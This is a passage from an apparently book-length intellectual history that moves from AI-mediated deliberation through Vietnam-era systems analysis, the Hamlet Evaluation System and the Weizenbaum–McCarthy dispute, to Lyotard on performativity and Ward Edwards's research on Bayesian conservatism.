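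The experiments involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Agreement among group members also rose by about eight percentage points on average. The successful statements followed the majority but included points from dissenters. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

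Critics replied that this is agreement without deliberation. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, pointed out that participants could not explain their feelings to people who disagreed with them, and that some minorities may be too small to influence the statement even when the decision affects them most. The design is also open to Habermas's objection to decision theory. At the central step, the system treats people's opinions as data, predicts what they will accept and searches for the text with the best score. A person might endorse the result because the group's reasons convinced her or because the statement was vague and well written, and the endorsement figures are the same either way.

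The round of criticism is the best answer to this objection, since people can reject the statement and say why. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the system does not check facts, keep people on the subject or moderate a discussion. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, they defended the approach by pointing out that it is hard for a democracy to have wide participation, serious discussion and political equality all at once, because a meeting small enough for everyone to speak leaves most citizens out. They argued that AI mediation might ease this conflict, but thought it would need more evidence and better theory.

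Habermas had addressed the same difficulty of scale in *Political Communication in Media Society* (2006), where he accepted that most citizens of a large society will follow political debate through the media and never join it face to face. He thought that such debate could still make decisions legitimate if the media were independent of political and economic power and the public could answer back. A company that owns the mediating system, trains it and chooses its objective would also have to meet the condition of independence.

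## The New Left, Vietnam and systems analysis, 1961–1975

Habermas feared that experts would take over political decisions by treating them as technical ones. American critics of the Vietnam War thought this was already happening in the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, previously president of the Ford Motor Company, became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and gave several senior posts to people from RAND. Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, became comptroller and recruited Alain Enthoven, a thirty-year-old economist who had worked for him there. Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalled that he had taken leave from RAND in 1960 because its studies seemed to end up in the files. By 1965 he was an assistant secretary with his own Systems Analysis office.

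### Program budgeting

Before 1961 each service drew up its own budget, and the Pentagon sorted spending by type, such as pay, construction and equipment. Hitch's Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System sorted it by purpose. It put the Navy's missile submarines in the same program as the Air Force's bombers and missiles, because they were all meant to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Analysts could then compare their cost and effectiveness.

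In a made-up example, 200 missiles could destroy 40 percent of an enemy's industry, 400 could destroy 50 percent and 600 could destroy 52 percent. The third 200 missiles cost as much as the first 200 but destroy only another 2 percent of the industry. Enthoven joked that economists learn this reasoning in their second year of college but believe it only after their doctorates. The defense writer Clark Murdock, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019), said that systems analysis relied more on such basic ideas than on advanced mathematics.

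The comparison cannot show whether 40 percent is enough. Pentagon officials decided that the United States needed to be able to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes Enthoven and his former aide Wayne Smith calling this figure a "judgment". Acquisition Talk's *Does blackboard economics translate to defense decisions?* (2021) reproduces a 1966 passage in which Enthoven said that the economic theory behind the reforms had been "a branch of moral philosophy in Adam Smith's day" before economists made it a usable instrument. He meant this as praise, but Horkheimer could have used it as an example of what had gone wrong with reason.

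### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The war in Vietnam had no front line, so officials could not track its progress by the movement of armies. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a computer system to measure progress in the countryside. Belcher recounts in *Sensing, Territory, Population* how Dorothy Clark, Charles Wyman and the CIA officer George Allen designed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks. Officials had good reasons to want such a system. American advisers had been sending long narrative reports that few commanders read, and observers came back from the countryside with very different impressions. A RAND analyst had also warned that many advisers were prejudiced against the Vietnamese, and standard questions seemed to leave less room for prejudice.

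Every month, advisers rated 11,355 hamlets on eighteen indicators. Nine dealt with enemy activity and security, and nine with administration, health, education and the economy. They graded each indicator from E, the worst, to A, the best. For economic programs, E meant that none had started, C meant that basic ones were under way and people were interested, and A meant that most were well advanced in response to popular demand. Staff in Saigon put each hamlet's ratings on a punched card, and a machine used the cards to produce averages, maps and a national indicator of progress.

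Averaging the ratings hid large differences between hamlets. If we count E as 1 and A as 5, a hamlet with an A on all nine security indicators and an E on the other nine averages 3, which is a C. So does a hamlet that has good schools and clinics but is entered by guerrillas every night. An official could see the difference only in the separate ratings.

Officials also wanted to know what share of the population was secure, but that share could rise even if nobody became more loyal to the government. Suppose 10,000 people live in secure hamlets and 10,000 in contested ones. If bombing drives 4,000 people from the contested hamlets into the secure ones, the secure share rises from 50 to 70 percent. According to the historian Gregory Daddis, whom Belcher cites, American operations had made about three million South Vietnamese homeless by 1967.

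Advisers had to judge what villagers thought, but most advisers could not speak Vietnamese. They depended on local officials, who were partly reporting on their own work. To be rated A, a hamlet also had to go a month without enemy incidents, but a hamlet could be quiet because the guerrillas had left or because they controlled it so fully that they had no reason to attack. Other indicators covered secret political activity, which was much harder for a foreigner to see.

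The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to check the ratings, and its researchers began fieldwork in August 1967. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts. Pool and colleagues found the system reasonably reliable for trends in security and less clearly so for development. They saw no sign that advisers were inflating their scores, although Belcher cites a later assessment that advisers were under pressure to show improvement. They said they had tested reliability and not validity, since they had no independent measure of pacification, so agreement between raters did not show that the ratings were accurate.

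Even so, they called the system "a very useful tool" for measuring overall progress, a stronger claim than their test supported. Belcher concludes that the Johnson administration's wish for one simple measure of progress misled both officials and the public. The national score also could not show whether the enemy could still mount a large offensive, as it did in South Vietnam's cities at Tet in January 1968. Hunt reports in *New Directions* that Nixon's White House later found the results vague and ambiguous. The ratings did contain information, however, and *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses them to show that the killing of civilians depended on how much territory each side controlled.

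The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported, did the most harm in the field. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas 2017) argues that the totals were probably within 15 or 20 percent of the truth, because many of the deaths came from artillery and bombing, which were assessed more cautiously. But officers on short tours needed results, and killing was the fastest way to produce them. In Operation Speedy Express, the Ninth Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies, which suggests that many of the dead were unarmed. At headquarters, the theory that used the count was wrong. American commanders expected to kill soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, but they underestimated how many losses it would accept and how often its troops could avoid a fight.

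Measures such as the body count came from statistical management, which McNamara had practiced in the wartime Air Force and at Ford. They owed little to the theory of rational choice, since counting bodies did not involve maximizing expected utility or solving a game. A good systems analyst would have compared the strategy with its alternatives before choosing what to count. Critics of the Vietnam War often attacked statistical management, rational choice theory and systems analysis together.

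### Raskin and Chomsky on the experts

Marcus Raskin served on the staff of Kennedy's National Security Council before becoming a critic of it. In November 1963 he published "The Megadeath Intellectuals" in The New York Review of Books. A megadeath was the strategists' unit for a million deaths. Raskin granted that defense institutes had produced some valuable papers, but concluded that their main function was "to justify and extend the existence of their employers". There were many such employees by then. Friedman (1963), in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers*, cited a newspaper estimate that five thousand academics from the Cambridge area alone were consulting in Washington.

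Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's air-base study, replied to Raskin the next month in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He argued that a man may choose an employer who shares his beliefs, so his pay is not evidence of whether those beliefs are true. He added that analysts had developed theories of restraint in war in opposition to the official policy of massive retaliation, and that McNamara's "whiz kids" did more to limit military spending than Raskin's allies did.

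Wohlstetter was right that Raskin had to answer the arguments themselves. But a sponsor can shape a field without corrupting anyone in it. If the Air Force pays for ten honest studies of bombers and none of disarmament, policymakers will know much more about bombers than about disarmament.

In *The Responsibility of Intellectuals* (1967), the linguist Noam Chomsky asked whether experts had any knowledge that entitled them to the last word on Vietnam. The writer Irving Kristol had contrasted responsible critics of the war with unreasonable protesters, who were often mathematicians, chemists or philosophers without contacts in Washington. Chomsky answered that no theory or important information "beyond the comprehension of the layman" made policy immune from criticism.

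One of Chomsky's examples was Thomas Schelling, who told a House committee in January 1965 that if all Asia became Communist, the West would lose access to a large part of the world and the United States might lose its self-confidence. Chomsky found this astonishing. The testimony suits his argument well because it contains no game theory, only a political opinion that any citizen could dispute. But one example can't show that experts never know anything relevant, and some of the statistics on the war were both technical and secret.

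Enthoven recalled that in 1967 President Johnson invited him and other young officials with doctorates to lunch and asked why intellectuals were so hostile. Enthoven said that the main reason was Vietnam and that the president should explain the war better. The group then debated whether Johnson should appear in public more or less often, and in Enthoven's account no one suggested that the intellectuals might be right. Enthoven later wished he had told Johnson that his speeches were too simple for such a complicated war.

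### Rapoport's criticism from inside game theory

Anatol Rapoport was a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan who used game theory in his research. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he accepted its theorems but objected to the way strategists applied them. Before strategists could calculate anything, they had to decide what each side wanted and treat the other side as an opponent.

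Take a government that must choose whether to arm or disarm. An analyst ranks its outcomes from 4, the best, to 1:

| | Analyst's first guess | With the top two switched |
|---|---|---|
| It arms alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both disarm | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It disarms alone | 1 | 1 |

Under the first ranking, the government should arm whatever its rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the second, if it thinks the rival will disarm with probability p, disarming is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. It should disarm if p is above one half. The two rankings can lead to opposite policies, and the theory provides no way to tell which ranking is correct. If both governments follow the first and arm, each will see the other's weapons as proof that the ranking was right.

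Rapoport had a similar worry about probabilities. There is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate how often a policy leads to one. An official can still assign a probability by Savage's method, but may then mistake a personal opinion for a measurement. Rapoport also thought conscience works differently from strategy. Someone who believes it is wrong to threaten to destroy a city does not want an analyst to weigh that belief against the benefits of the threat.

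Game theorists can answer part of this. They can write down either ranking, and Schelling had already analyzed two governments that would both prefer peace but fear each other. But Rapoport was criticizing the choice of game, which comes before the mathematics, and a strategist who chooses badly will not find the mistake by calculating more carefully.

### Green, Hoos and the limits of the method

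In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green raised similar doubts about deterrence theory as a whole. He argued that its apparent rigor concealed untested political and moral assumptions, and that deterrence theorists therefore had no scientific authority for their conclusions, however carefully they had reasoned from those assumptions.

By then the methods had spread beyond defense. In 1965 Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt program budgeting, and California had hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transport and the handling of government information. The sociologist Ida Hoos examined this work in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) and found that engineers who knew little about a social problem tended to redefine it to suit their techniques and leave out what they could not quantify. For instance, an analyst who uses arrest records to study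 crime is partly measuring where the police patrol.

White (1971) offered a reasonable defense of systems analysis in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making*. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had objected that nobody knows how to compare one person's utility with another's. White replied that a government makes such a comparison anyway when it spends its next dollar on a supersonic airliner instead of a poverty program. He thought analysis could make these choices clearer, though it "does not replace politics". To those who preferred small political adjustments to comprehensive plans, he replied that the United States had got into Vietnam by small adjustments.

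### Did systems analysts run the war?

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith (1971) defended their office's record. Barrett's review of the book for Time, *Too Little McNamara?*, gives some of their examples. The Army had compared NATO with the Warsaw Pact by counting divisions, ignoring the greater firepower and support of American ones. Once analysts measured the forces themselves, they could compare the two sides realistically. Parts of the Navy had resisted the Polaris missile submarine because they feared losing money for other ships. The services' dislike of the office is further evidence that it constrained them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* noted the irony that McNamara's experts came from RAND, which the Air Force had created.

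Enthoven and Smith argued in their defense that there had been too little analysis of Vietnam. They wrote that their office had no part in the main decisions and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the studies it offered. One study found that even if the body counts were accurate, the enemy had enough men to fight for years. Another found that North Vietnam could replace what American bombing destroyed. Both contradicted official optimism, though the bombing study came after the policy was under way.

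This is good evidence that systems analysts did not choose the war or its strategy. But they did take part in the war effort. Enthoven flew to Hawaii about once a month to help keep the forces in Vietnam from running short of bombs, and Belcher names his office among those that commissioned the Hamlet Evaluation System. Thayer's *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* collects the analysts' papers on how the war was going in twelve volumes.

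Wohlstetter explained the failure differently. His *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968) answered Richard Barnet, Raskin's partner at the Institute for Policy Studies, who blamed the war on a national security bureaucracy that turned means into ends. Wohlstetter pointed out that revolutionaries forget their ends too, and that systems analysts had made some of the best arguments against the supersonic airliner. But he agreed that officials had thought far too little about ends in Vietnam. They had kept asking how many troops to send and which targets to bomb, when the basic questions were "not how much, but what for?" He thought the United States should have protected villagers while a workable government developed, or recognized that it could not.

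This is close to Horkheimer's complaint, and it comes from a founder of systems analysis. It also exposes a weakness in Enthoven and Smith's defense. They could show that the bombing was inefficient, but an efficient war can still have the wrong aim. Wohlstetter thought a good analyst would also question the aim. He may be right, but an office that worked for the Secretary of Defense could not easily do so.

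### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, whose urn examples had challenged Savage's theory, moved from RAND to the Pentagon in 1964 as an assistant to John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest advisers. He then spent two years in Vietnam and returned to RAND in 1967. That year McNamara commissioned a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam, which Ellsberg helped write. In June 1968, Barnet presented his attack on the national security bureaucracy at a conference in Chicago, and Ellsberg arranged for RAND's staff to read it.

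Ellsberg read the whole history in 1969 and concluded that four presidents had misled the public about the war. He had also met young men who were willing to go to prison rather than fight. That October he began photocopying RAND's copy, about 7,000 pages, with the help of his former colleague Anthony Russo. He tried to interest members of Congress in it and then gave it to the *New York Times*, which began publishing it in June 1971. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, but a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

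Ellsberg kept his old way of thinking when he turned against the war. In a 1971 essay, he argued that the presidents had behaved as if they followed two rules. The first was not to lose South Vietnam before the next election. The second was to avoid drastic steps, such as sending ground troops, unless the first rule required them. A president who follows these rules will do just enough to postpone defeat, even if his advisers tell him it won't bring victory. If Ellsberg was right, better measurements would have changed little, because the presidents were already getting bad news.

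The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote "Lying in Politics" (1971) about the Pentagon Papers. She was struck that intelligence agencies had so often reported the facts correctly, to so little effect. She blamed this partly on the government's concern with its image and partly on its "problem-solvers", confident men from universities and think tanks who preferred theories and calculations to judgment. McNaughton's memorandum of March 1965 fits her description. It divided America's aims into percentages: 70 percent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 percent to give its people a better life. Nobody could calculate anything from these numbers, which resemble decision theory but are neither probabilities nor utilities. Arendt's account is less fair to Enthoven's staff, who were also problem-solvers but had used calculation to challenge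 the official story.

### How much came from Frankfurt

The New Left, the loose movement of students and intellectuals behind much of the protest, did read Marcuse, but Raskin published his attack before *One-Dimensional Man* appeared. The Port Huron Statement was the 1962 program of Students for a Democratic Society, and its main author, Tom Hayden, drew on the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who had described a "power elite" of generals, executives and politicians. Chomsky opened his essay with articles that Dwight Macdonald, an American radical, had written in the 1940s about responsibility for war crimes. Rapoport started from game theory, and Hoos started from government contracts in California.

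Arendt is the hardest to classify. She was a German exile who knew the same philosophical tradition as Horkheimer and Adorno, but she had studied with Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, and she disliked Adorno. Mills and the Frankfurt School both drew on Weber, whom Mills had studied closely and helped translate. This documented shared source explains their similarity on this point, but it does not make the American criticism a product of Frankfurt theory.

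## Weizenbaum and Lyotard on computers and efficiency, 1976–1984

Most critics of the Vietnam War attacked the experts who did the calculating and the government that employed them. In the late 1970s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard asked how computers were changing the way people reason and what they count as knowledge. According to Brey (2001), RAND had earlier hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate an artificial intelligence research program led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and he concluded in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that they were on the wrong track.

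### Deciding and choosing

In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. In its best-known role it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Someone who typed that she was unhappy might be asked why. People credited the program with understanding, a habit now called the ELIZA effect and familiar from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some psychiatrists hoped that programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum was alarmed, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

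Weizenbaum's book distinguishes deciding from choosing, as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains. Deciding is calculation, so a programmer can in principle program it. Choosing requires judgment, which also considers emotions and other things that do not fit into a calculation. A program could decide on a prison sentence from the offense and the defendant's record, but a judge who considers whether the defendant deserves mercy is choosing.

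The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among the tasks Weizenbaum wanted to keep from computers. One of his reasons was that nobody fully understands a very large program. We may know in general how a chess program works without knowing why it made a particular move.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated a line from his book saying that he saw "no way to put a bound on" how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought that a computer's intelligence, however powerful, would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does.

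Expected utility theory describes how an agent with a given utility function decides, in Weizenbaum's sense, but leaves open how she came to have that function. Even if a programmer gave mercy a weight like anything else, somebody would still have to choose the weight, so the distinction between deciding and choosing survives. But the distinction does not show that computers should stay out of the courts, because a legislature could choose the weights and let a machine apply them, much as clerks apply a tax table. To rule this out, Weizenbaum needs the further claim that each case calls for a fresh judgment, which is plausible for murder but much less so for parking fines.

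### Instrumental reason and Vietnam

Weizenbaum called one chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". He quoted Horkheimer's complaint that aims such as justice had lost their rational authority, and the quotation is a documented link between the Frankfurt School and criticism of AI. Weizenbaum added that the computer had become such a common metaphor for thought that people saw every problem as technical.

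One of Weizenbaum's examples came from the Vietnam War. *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes a group of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They could have argued that officials would have ignored a protest and that mines might kill fewer people than bombs. But by offering a substitute, they accepted that the United States would go on fighting in this way, which had troubled them in the first place.

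Weizenbaum also worried about Defense Department-funded research in AI laboratories. He wrote that the main sponsor of one speech-recognition project saw it as a long step toward a fully automated battlefield. He expected large organizations to use the same technology for eavesdropping. As evidence he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cable and telex messages leaving the country and sorting them by computer. According to the report, the agency was not doing this with telephone calls, and Weizenbaum thought this was only because computers could not yet recognize speech.

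*Joseph Weizenbaum* quotes a passage near the end of the book in which Weizenbaum told teachers that instrumental reason alone could not make anyone a whole person. He said that becoming one takes courage and a willingness to accept risks, and he asked what such words could mean when applied to a machine.

### McCarthy's review

John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book in March 1976. The review, "An Unreasonable Book", later opened his collection *Defending AI Research*. McCarthy (1976) grouped Weizenbaum with the technology critics Lewis Mumford, Theodore Roszak and Jacques Ellul, who in his view considered the scientific picture of the world morally wrong. He also complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them.

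McCarthy claimed that Weizenbaum's book owed much of its rhetoric and politics to the New Left. Weizenbaum compared this to calling someone a "pinko". McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, wrote that he had been struck by the chapter title about instrumental reason and by a passage associating "logicality" with American policy in Vietnam. He agreed to drop the sentence unless he could make the point more clearly. But he had wanted to defend the Defense Department, because he thought the estrangement between scientists and the military had hurt the country.

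McCarthy had a better argument about the word "rationality". He wrote that if the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, we should blame the assumptions. This is a good answer to anyone who blames logic for the war's misleading statistics. But it does not address the story about the landmines, because those scientists may have reasoned correctly from true assumptions. Weizenbaum objected that they had not trusted that a moral reason would count.

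Weizenbaum and McCarthy also disagreed about computer psychotherapy. Weizenbaum pointed out that lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders too, and asked what patients lost in the process. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as objects, and that this view of people would damage the whole culture. McCarthy replied that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but proposed to discuss its morality on the assumption that researchers would test it for benefits and side effects, as they would any other treatment. Such a trial could show whether patients feel worse about themselves, but Weizenbaum's larger fear is hard to test because a trial could not easily detect a slow change in how everyone else thinks about people.

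McCarthy did not accept that a computer's different experience would stop it from understanding people. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, which shows that understanding is possible without much of the usual sensory experience. But deaf-blind people still have human bodies and families, which is the kind of experience Weizenbaum had in mind.

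McCarthy conceded another point after Weizenbaum asked whether he relied on science to know that his children were his own. He admitted that he had been wrong to call science the main source of knowledge and now called it the main reliable source of general knowledge, though this version did not satisfy him either.

Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", and McCarthy's most practical question was how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding it. He also asked whether AI research should still be supported. He feared that such language would help people who wanted the power to approve or forbid scientific work. Weizenbaum had given examples but no rule, and he did not believe people needed experts to guide them on moral questions. This leaves the decision to each scientist's conscience, which does little to settle disagreements among them.

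Other reviewers at Stanford were milder. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who already knew about computers could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found both careful analysis and passionate pleading in it. McCarthy challenged Weizenbaum to a debate at MIT that would leave out the Defense Department. That September, Weizenbaum (1976) reported that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change his.

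### Lyotard on money and proof

Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) as a report on knowledge for the council of universities of the Quebec government. He argued that modern science had justified itself with grand stories, such as that knowledge would set humanity free, and that people no longer believed them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi finds this argument unexciting, "a pale echo" of Weber's warning to students not to expect science to support their values. Lyotard's claim about what had replaced the stories was newer. He argued that governments and companies now judged knowledge by performativity, a system's ratio of output to input.

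If one laboratory analyzes 1,000 blood samples for $10,000 and another analyzes 600 for $3,000, the second has the higher performativity because it spends $5 per result instead of $10. This ratio does not show whether the results are true or whether anyone needed them.

Lyotard borrowed the idea of a language game from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each kind of talk has its own rules, so we ask whether a scientific statement is true, whether a law is just and whether a technique is efficient. Efficiency enters science through the need for proof. A scientist has to support her statement with observations, but her senses are limited and sometimes wrong, so she needs instruments, and instruments cost money. "No money, no proof," Lyotard wrote, and he concluded that the wealthiest have the best chance of being right. Companies then use the science to make products to sell, and put part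 of the income back into research. Funders want research that increases their power, and researchers who cannot claim that their field contributes to it, even indirectly, lose their funding.

Lyotard argued that in universities, students and governments stop asking whether something is true and ask what use it is. He predicted that computers would add a further test, and that researchers would abandon any knowledge that could not be translated into quantities of information. He also asked who would control the knowledge that remained, and who would decide which data were forbidden if a company such as IBM put data banks into orbit.

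Institutions did use performativity, the ratio of output to input, as a criterion. RAND's air-base study and McNamara's Pentagon budgets both relied on such comparisons. AI developers now compare language models by their scores on standard tests, sometimes alongside the cost of each task. In all these cases, somebody has to choose what counts as output before calculating the ratio.

Lyotard's account of performativity is less convincing as a description of research in general. He acknowledged that companies and governments fund basic research at a loss, sometimes for years, in the hope of a profitable discovery, and he counted this as performativity too. But if both profitable and unprofitable research fit the theory, it is hard to say what funding would not. The claim can be tested only if we specify the output and how long the funder is prepared to wait for it.

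Lyotard also moves too quickly from being wealthy to being right. A drug company that pays for a large trial may learn that its drug does not work. Its money determines which question gets answered but, if the company is honest, does not affect the answer. Lyotard's argument is more persuasive as an account of which truths we discover.

Lyotard predicted that knowledge would be abandoned if it could not be translated into computer language. Engineers have since found ways to digitize photographs, speech and ordinary prose, so this requirement excludes much less than he expected. His question about who controls the data has become more pressing.

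### Unstable systems

Managers can maximize output for a given input only if they can predict the output from the input. Lyotard gave two kinds of argument that such prediction is often impossible.

The first is that a manager would have to measure a system's entire state to control it perfectly, and measuring uses up resources. Lyotard cited a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an emperor orders a perfectly accurate map of his empire, and the country is ruined because everyone has to work on it. Following the physicist Léon Brillouin, Lyotard concluded that pursuing perfect control lowers the performance it is supposed to raise. He thought this explained why bureaucracies stifle the things they manage.

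Lyotard's second point is that some systems change abruptly. He illustrated the mathematician René Thom's work on such changes with a dog that is both angry and afraid. If only its anger grows, it will eventually attack, and if only its fear grows, it will run away. If both grow together, it may switch suddenly between attacking and fleeing, and nobody can predict which it will do. Lyotard combined this with quantum physics and Benoit Mandelbrot's work on irregular shapes, such as the coast of Brittany. He concluded that the theory of society as a stable, predictable system had "no scientific basis whatsoever".

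Lyotard's argument goes too far. Thom's equation shows where the sudden changes can happen, so the dog's owner could use it to keep the dog out of that region. Managers can also do without prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm by responding to the temperature, without forecasting the weather. Lyotard's argument counts against planners who need exact forecasts, but it is weak against the self-regulating system that Habermas feared, which only has to correct its mistakes.

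### Habermas, game theory and the data banks

Lyotard's main opponent among systems theorists was the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. As Lyotard read him, a society has to limit the number of messages it considers in order to decide quickly enough, and it has to shape people's wishes to suit its decisions. Lyotard called this "terror", meaning efficiency gained by threatening to exclude someone from the conversation.

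Habermas had used his theory of consensus to oppose Luhmann. "The cause is good, but the argument is not," Lyotard wrote. He thought Habermas wrongly assumed that all speakers could agree on rules for every language game, and that agreement was the purpose of discussion. In science, Lyotard argued, agreement is only temporary, and the important contributions disturb it. He called this paralogy, a move that may change the rules of the game, and distinguished it from innovation, which an existing system uses to become more efficient. He still believed in justice, but wanted any agreement about rules to be local and open to cancellation.

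Lyotard's objection is strongest where people disagree about what counts as a reason. If engineers want to build a road through a burial ground that a community holds sacred, better discussion may only make the disagreement clearer. But he also needed a general rule. He condemned terror in every language game, which is close to Habermas's condition that everyone affected be able to speak without being threatened.

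Lyotard returned to the dispute in a 1982 essay, which the 1984 English translation included as an appendix. Habermas had complained that modern life was divided into specialties controlled by experts, and hoped that art could help reconnect them. Lyotard asked what kind of unity Habermas had in mind. He distrusted the idea of a society in which everything has its place in a single whole.

Lyotard took some of his vocabulary from game theory. He described a scientific statement as a move, and nature as an indifferent opponent, like dice. The people a social scientist studies, however, can adopt a strategy against the scientist. A player who merely reacts does what her opponent has planned for, so Lyotard recommended unexpected moves. *Lyotard* (2021), a commentary on the book, takes this as an objection to cybernetics, which treats people as parts that respond reliably to a stimulus. Lyotard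 also quoted a game theorist who valued the theory as "a generator of ideas", a far more modest use than RAND had hoped for.

Lyotard ended *The Postmodern Condition* by proposing that the public have free access to the data banks. He wrote that computers could become a perfect instrument for controlling society, or they could give ordinary groups the information they need to debate its rules. Free access would lead to the second result. Discussion would then be a non-zero-sum game of perfect information, and because the supply of possible statements is inexhaustible, it would never get stuck in a minimax equilibrium.

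The game theory in this proposal is loose. Perfect information means players can see all earlier moves, as in chess, not that they have access to the same files. Non-zero-sum games can also settle into an equilibrium that no player has reason to leave, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. In practice, open access also favors people who can process a great deal of data, because data banks hold more than any user can master, as Lyotard noted. Companies have trained language models largely on text that anyone can read, but very few readers could pay for the computers to do the same.

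## From military-funded decision research to training against bias, 1954 to now

Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of battlefield planning. In the early 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards (1927–2005) tried to work out which part of a commander's reasoning a computer should take over. Edwards had introduced psychologists to rational choice theory in two literature reviews (1954 and 1961). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *1995 James McKeen Cattell Fellow Award*, these reviews gave behavioral decision theory its name, and Edwards ran the first experiments that compared people's judgments with Bayesian probability.

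The Air Force paid for much of this work at the University of Michigan. In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, Edwards (1965) reported on three years of research under an Air Force contract and thanked Leonard Savage for advice and criticism.

### Bookbags and poker chips

Savage's theory covers what a person should choose given her beliefs, and Bayes' rule is for changing those beliefs when she learns something. To get her new odds between two hypotheses, she multiplies her old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

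Edwards's simplest test used bookbags full of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, and the other has the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. A red chip is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, so each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of that bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 percent.

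People typically answer between 70 and 80 percent. Someone who says 75 percent is giving odds of 3 to 1, little more than one extra red chip would justify, though there are four. Edwards called this conservatism. He had first found it in a much harder task with four hypotheses and twelve possible observations. He tested several explanations. It made no difference whether people saw the evidence all at once or piece by piece. They were somewhat less conservative when they answered in odds, perhaps because a probability scale stops at 0 and 1, but most of the effect remained. They revised their estimates too much only when the evidence was almost uninformative.

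*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that the bias stayed constant as people saw more data. Edwards wrote in *Conservatism in human information processing* that people's opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires. This made the bias easy to describe and, he hoped, to correct.

### A machine for commanders

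Edwards complained that military command systems used the most advanced means to collect and display information, then left the commander to interpret it the way Alexander the Great would have. He had mostly tested college students, but he thought it very likely that commanders were conservative too.

His solution was a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, in which an expert judges the likelihood ratio for each report and a computer combines these ratios by Bayes' rule. In *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, Edwards (1966) gave an example in which radars watching for Soviet missiles detect an object that might be a missile or a satellite launch. No record of past cases gives the probability that this object is a missile, so Edwards used Savage's personal probabilities.

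Suppose, with invented figures, that the commander starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the object is a satellite. Three reports then arrive that are 5, 8 and 10 times as likely if it is a missile. Together they favor a missile by 400 to 1, so the odds on a satellite fall to 2.5 to 1, and the chance of a missile is 29 percent. But if the second and third reports repeat an error in the first, the odds on a satellite should still be 200 to 1. The computer can't detect this unless somebody has specified how the reports are related.

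In Edwards's largest experiment, PIP was at least twice as efficient as the next best system and four or five times as efficient as a system like those in use. Nobody could calculate the correct odds in that experiment, so it could not show how accurate PIP was. In a smaller experiment that had correct answers, PIP came fairly close to them, with errors in both directions.

### Engineers and lawyers

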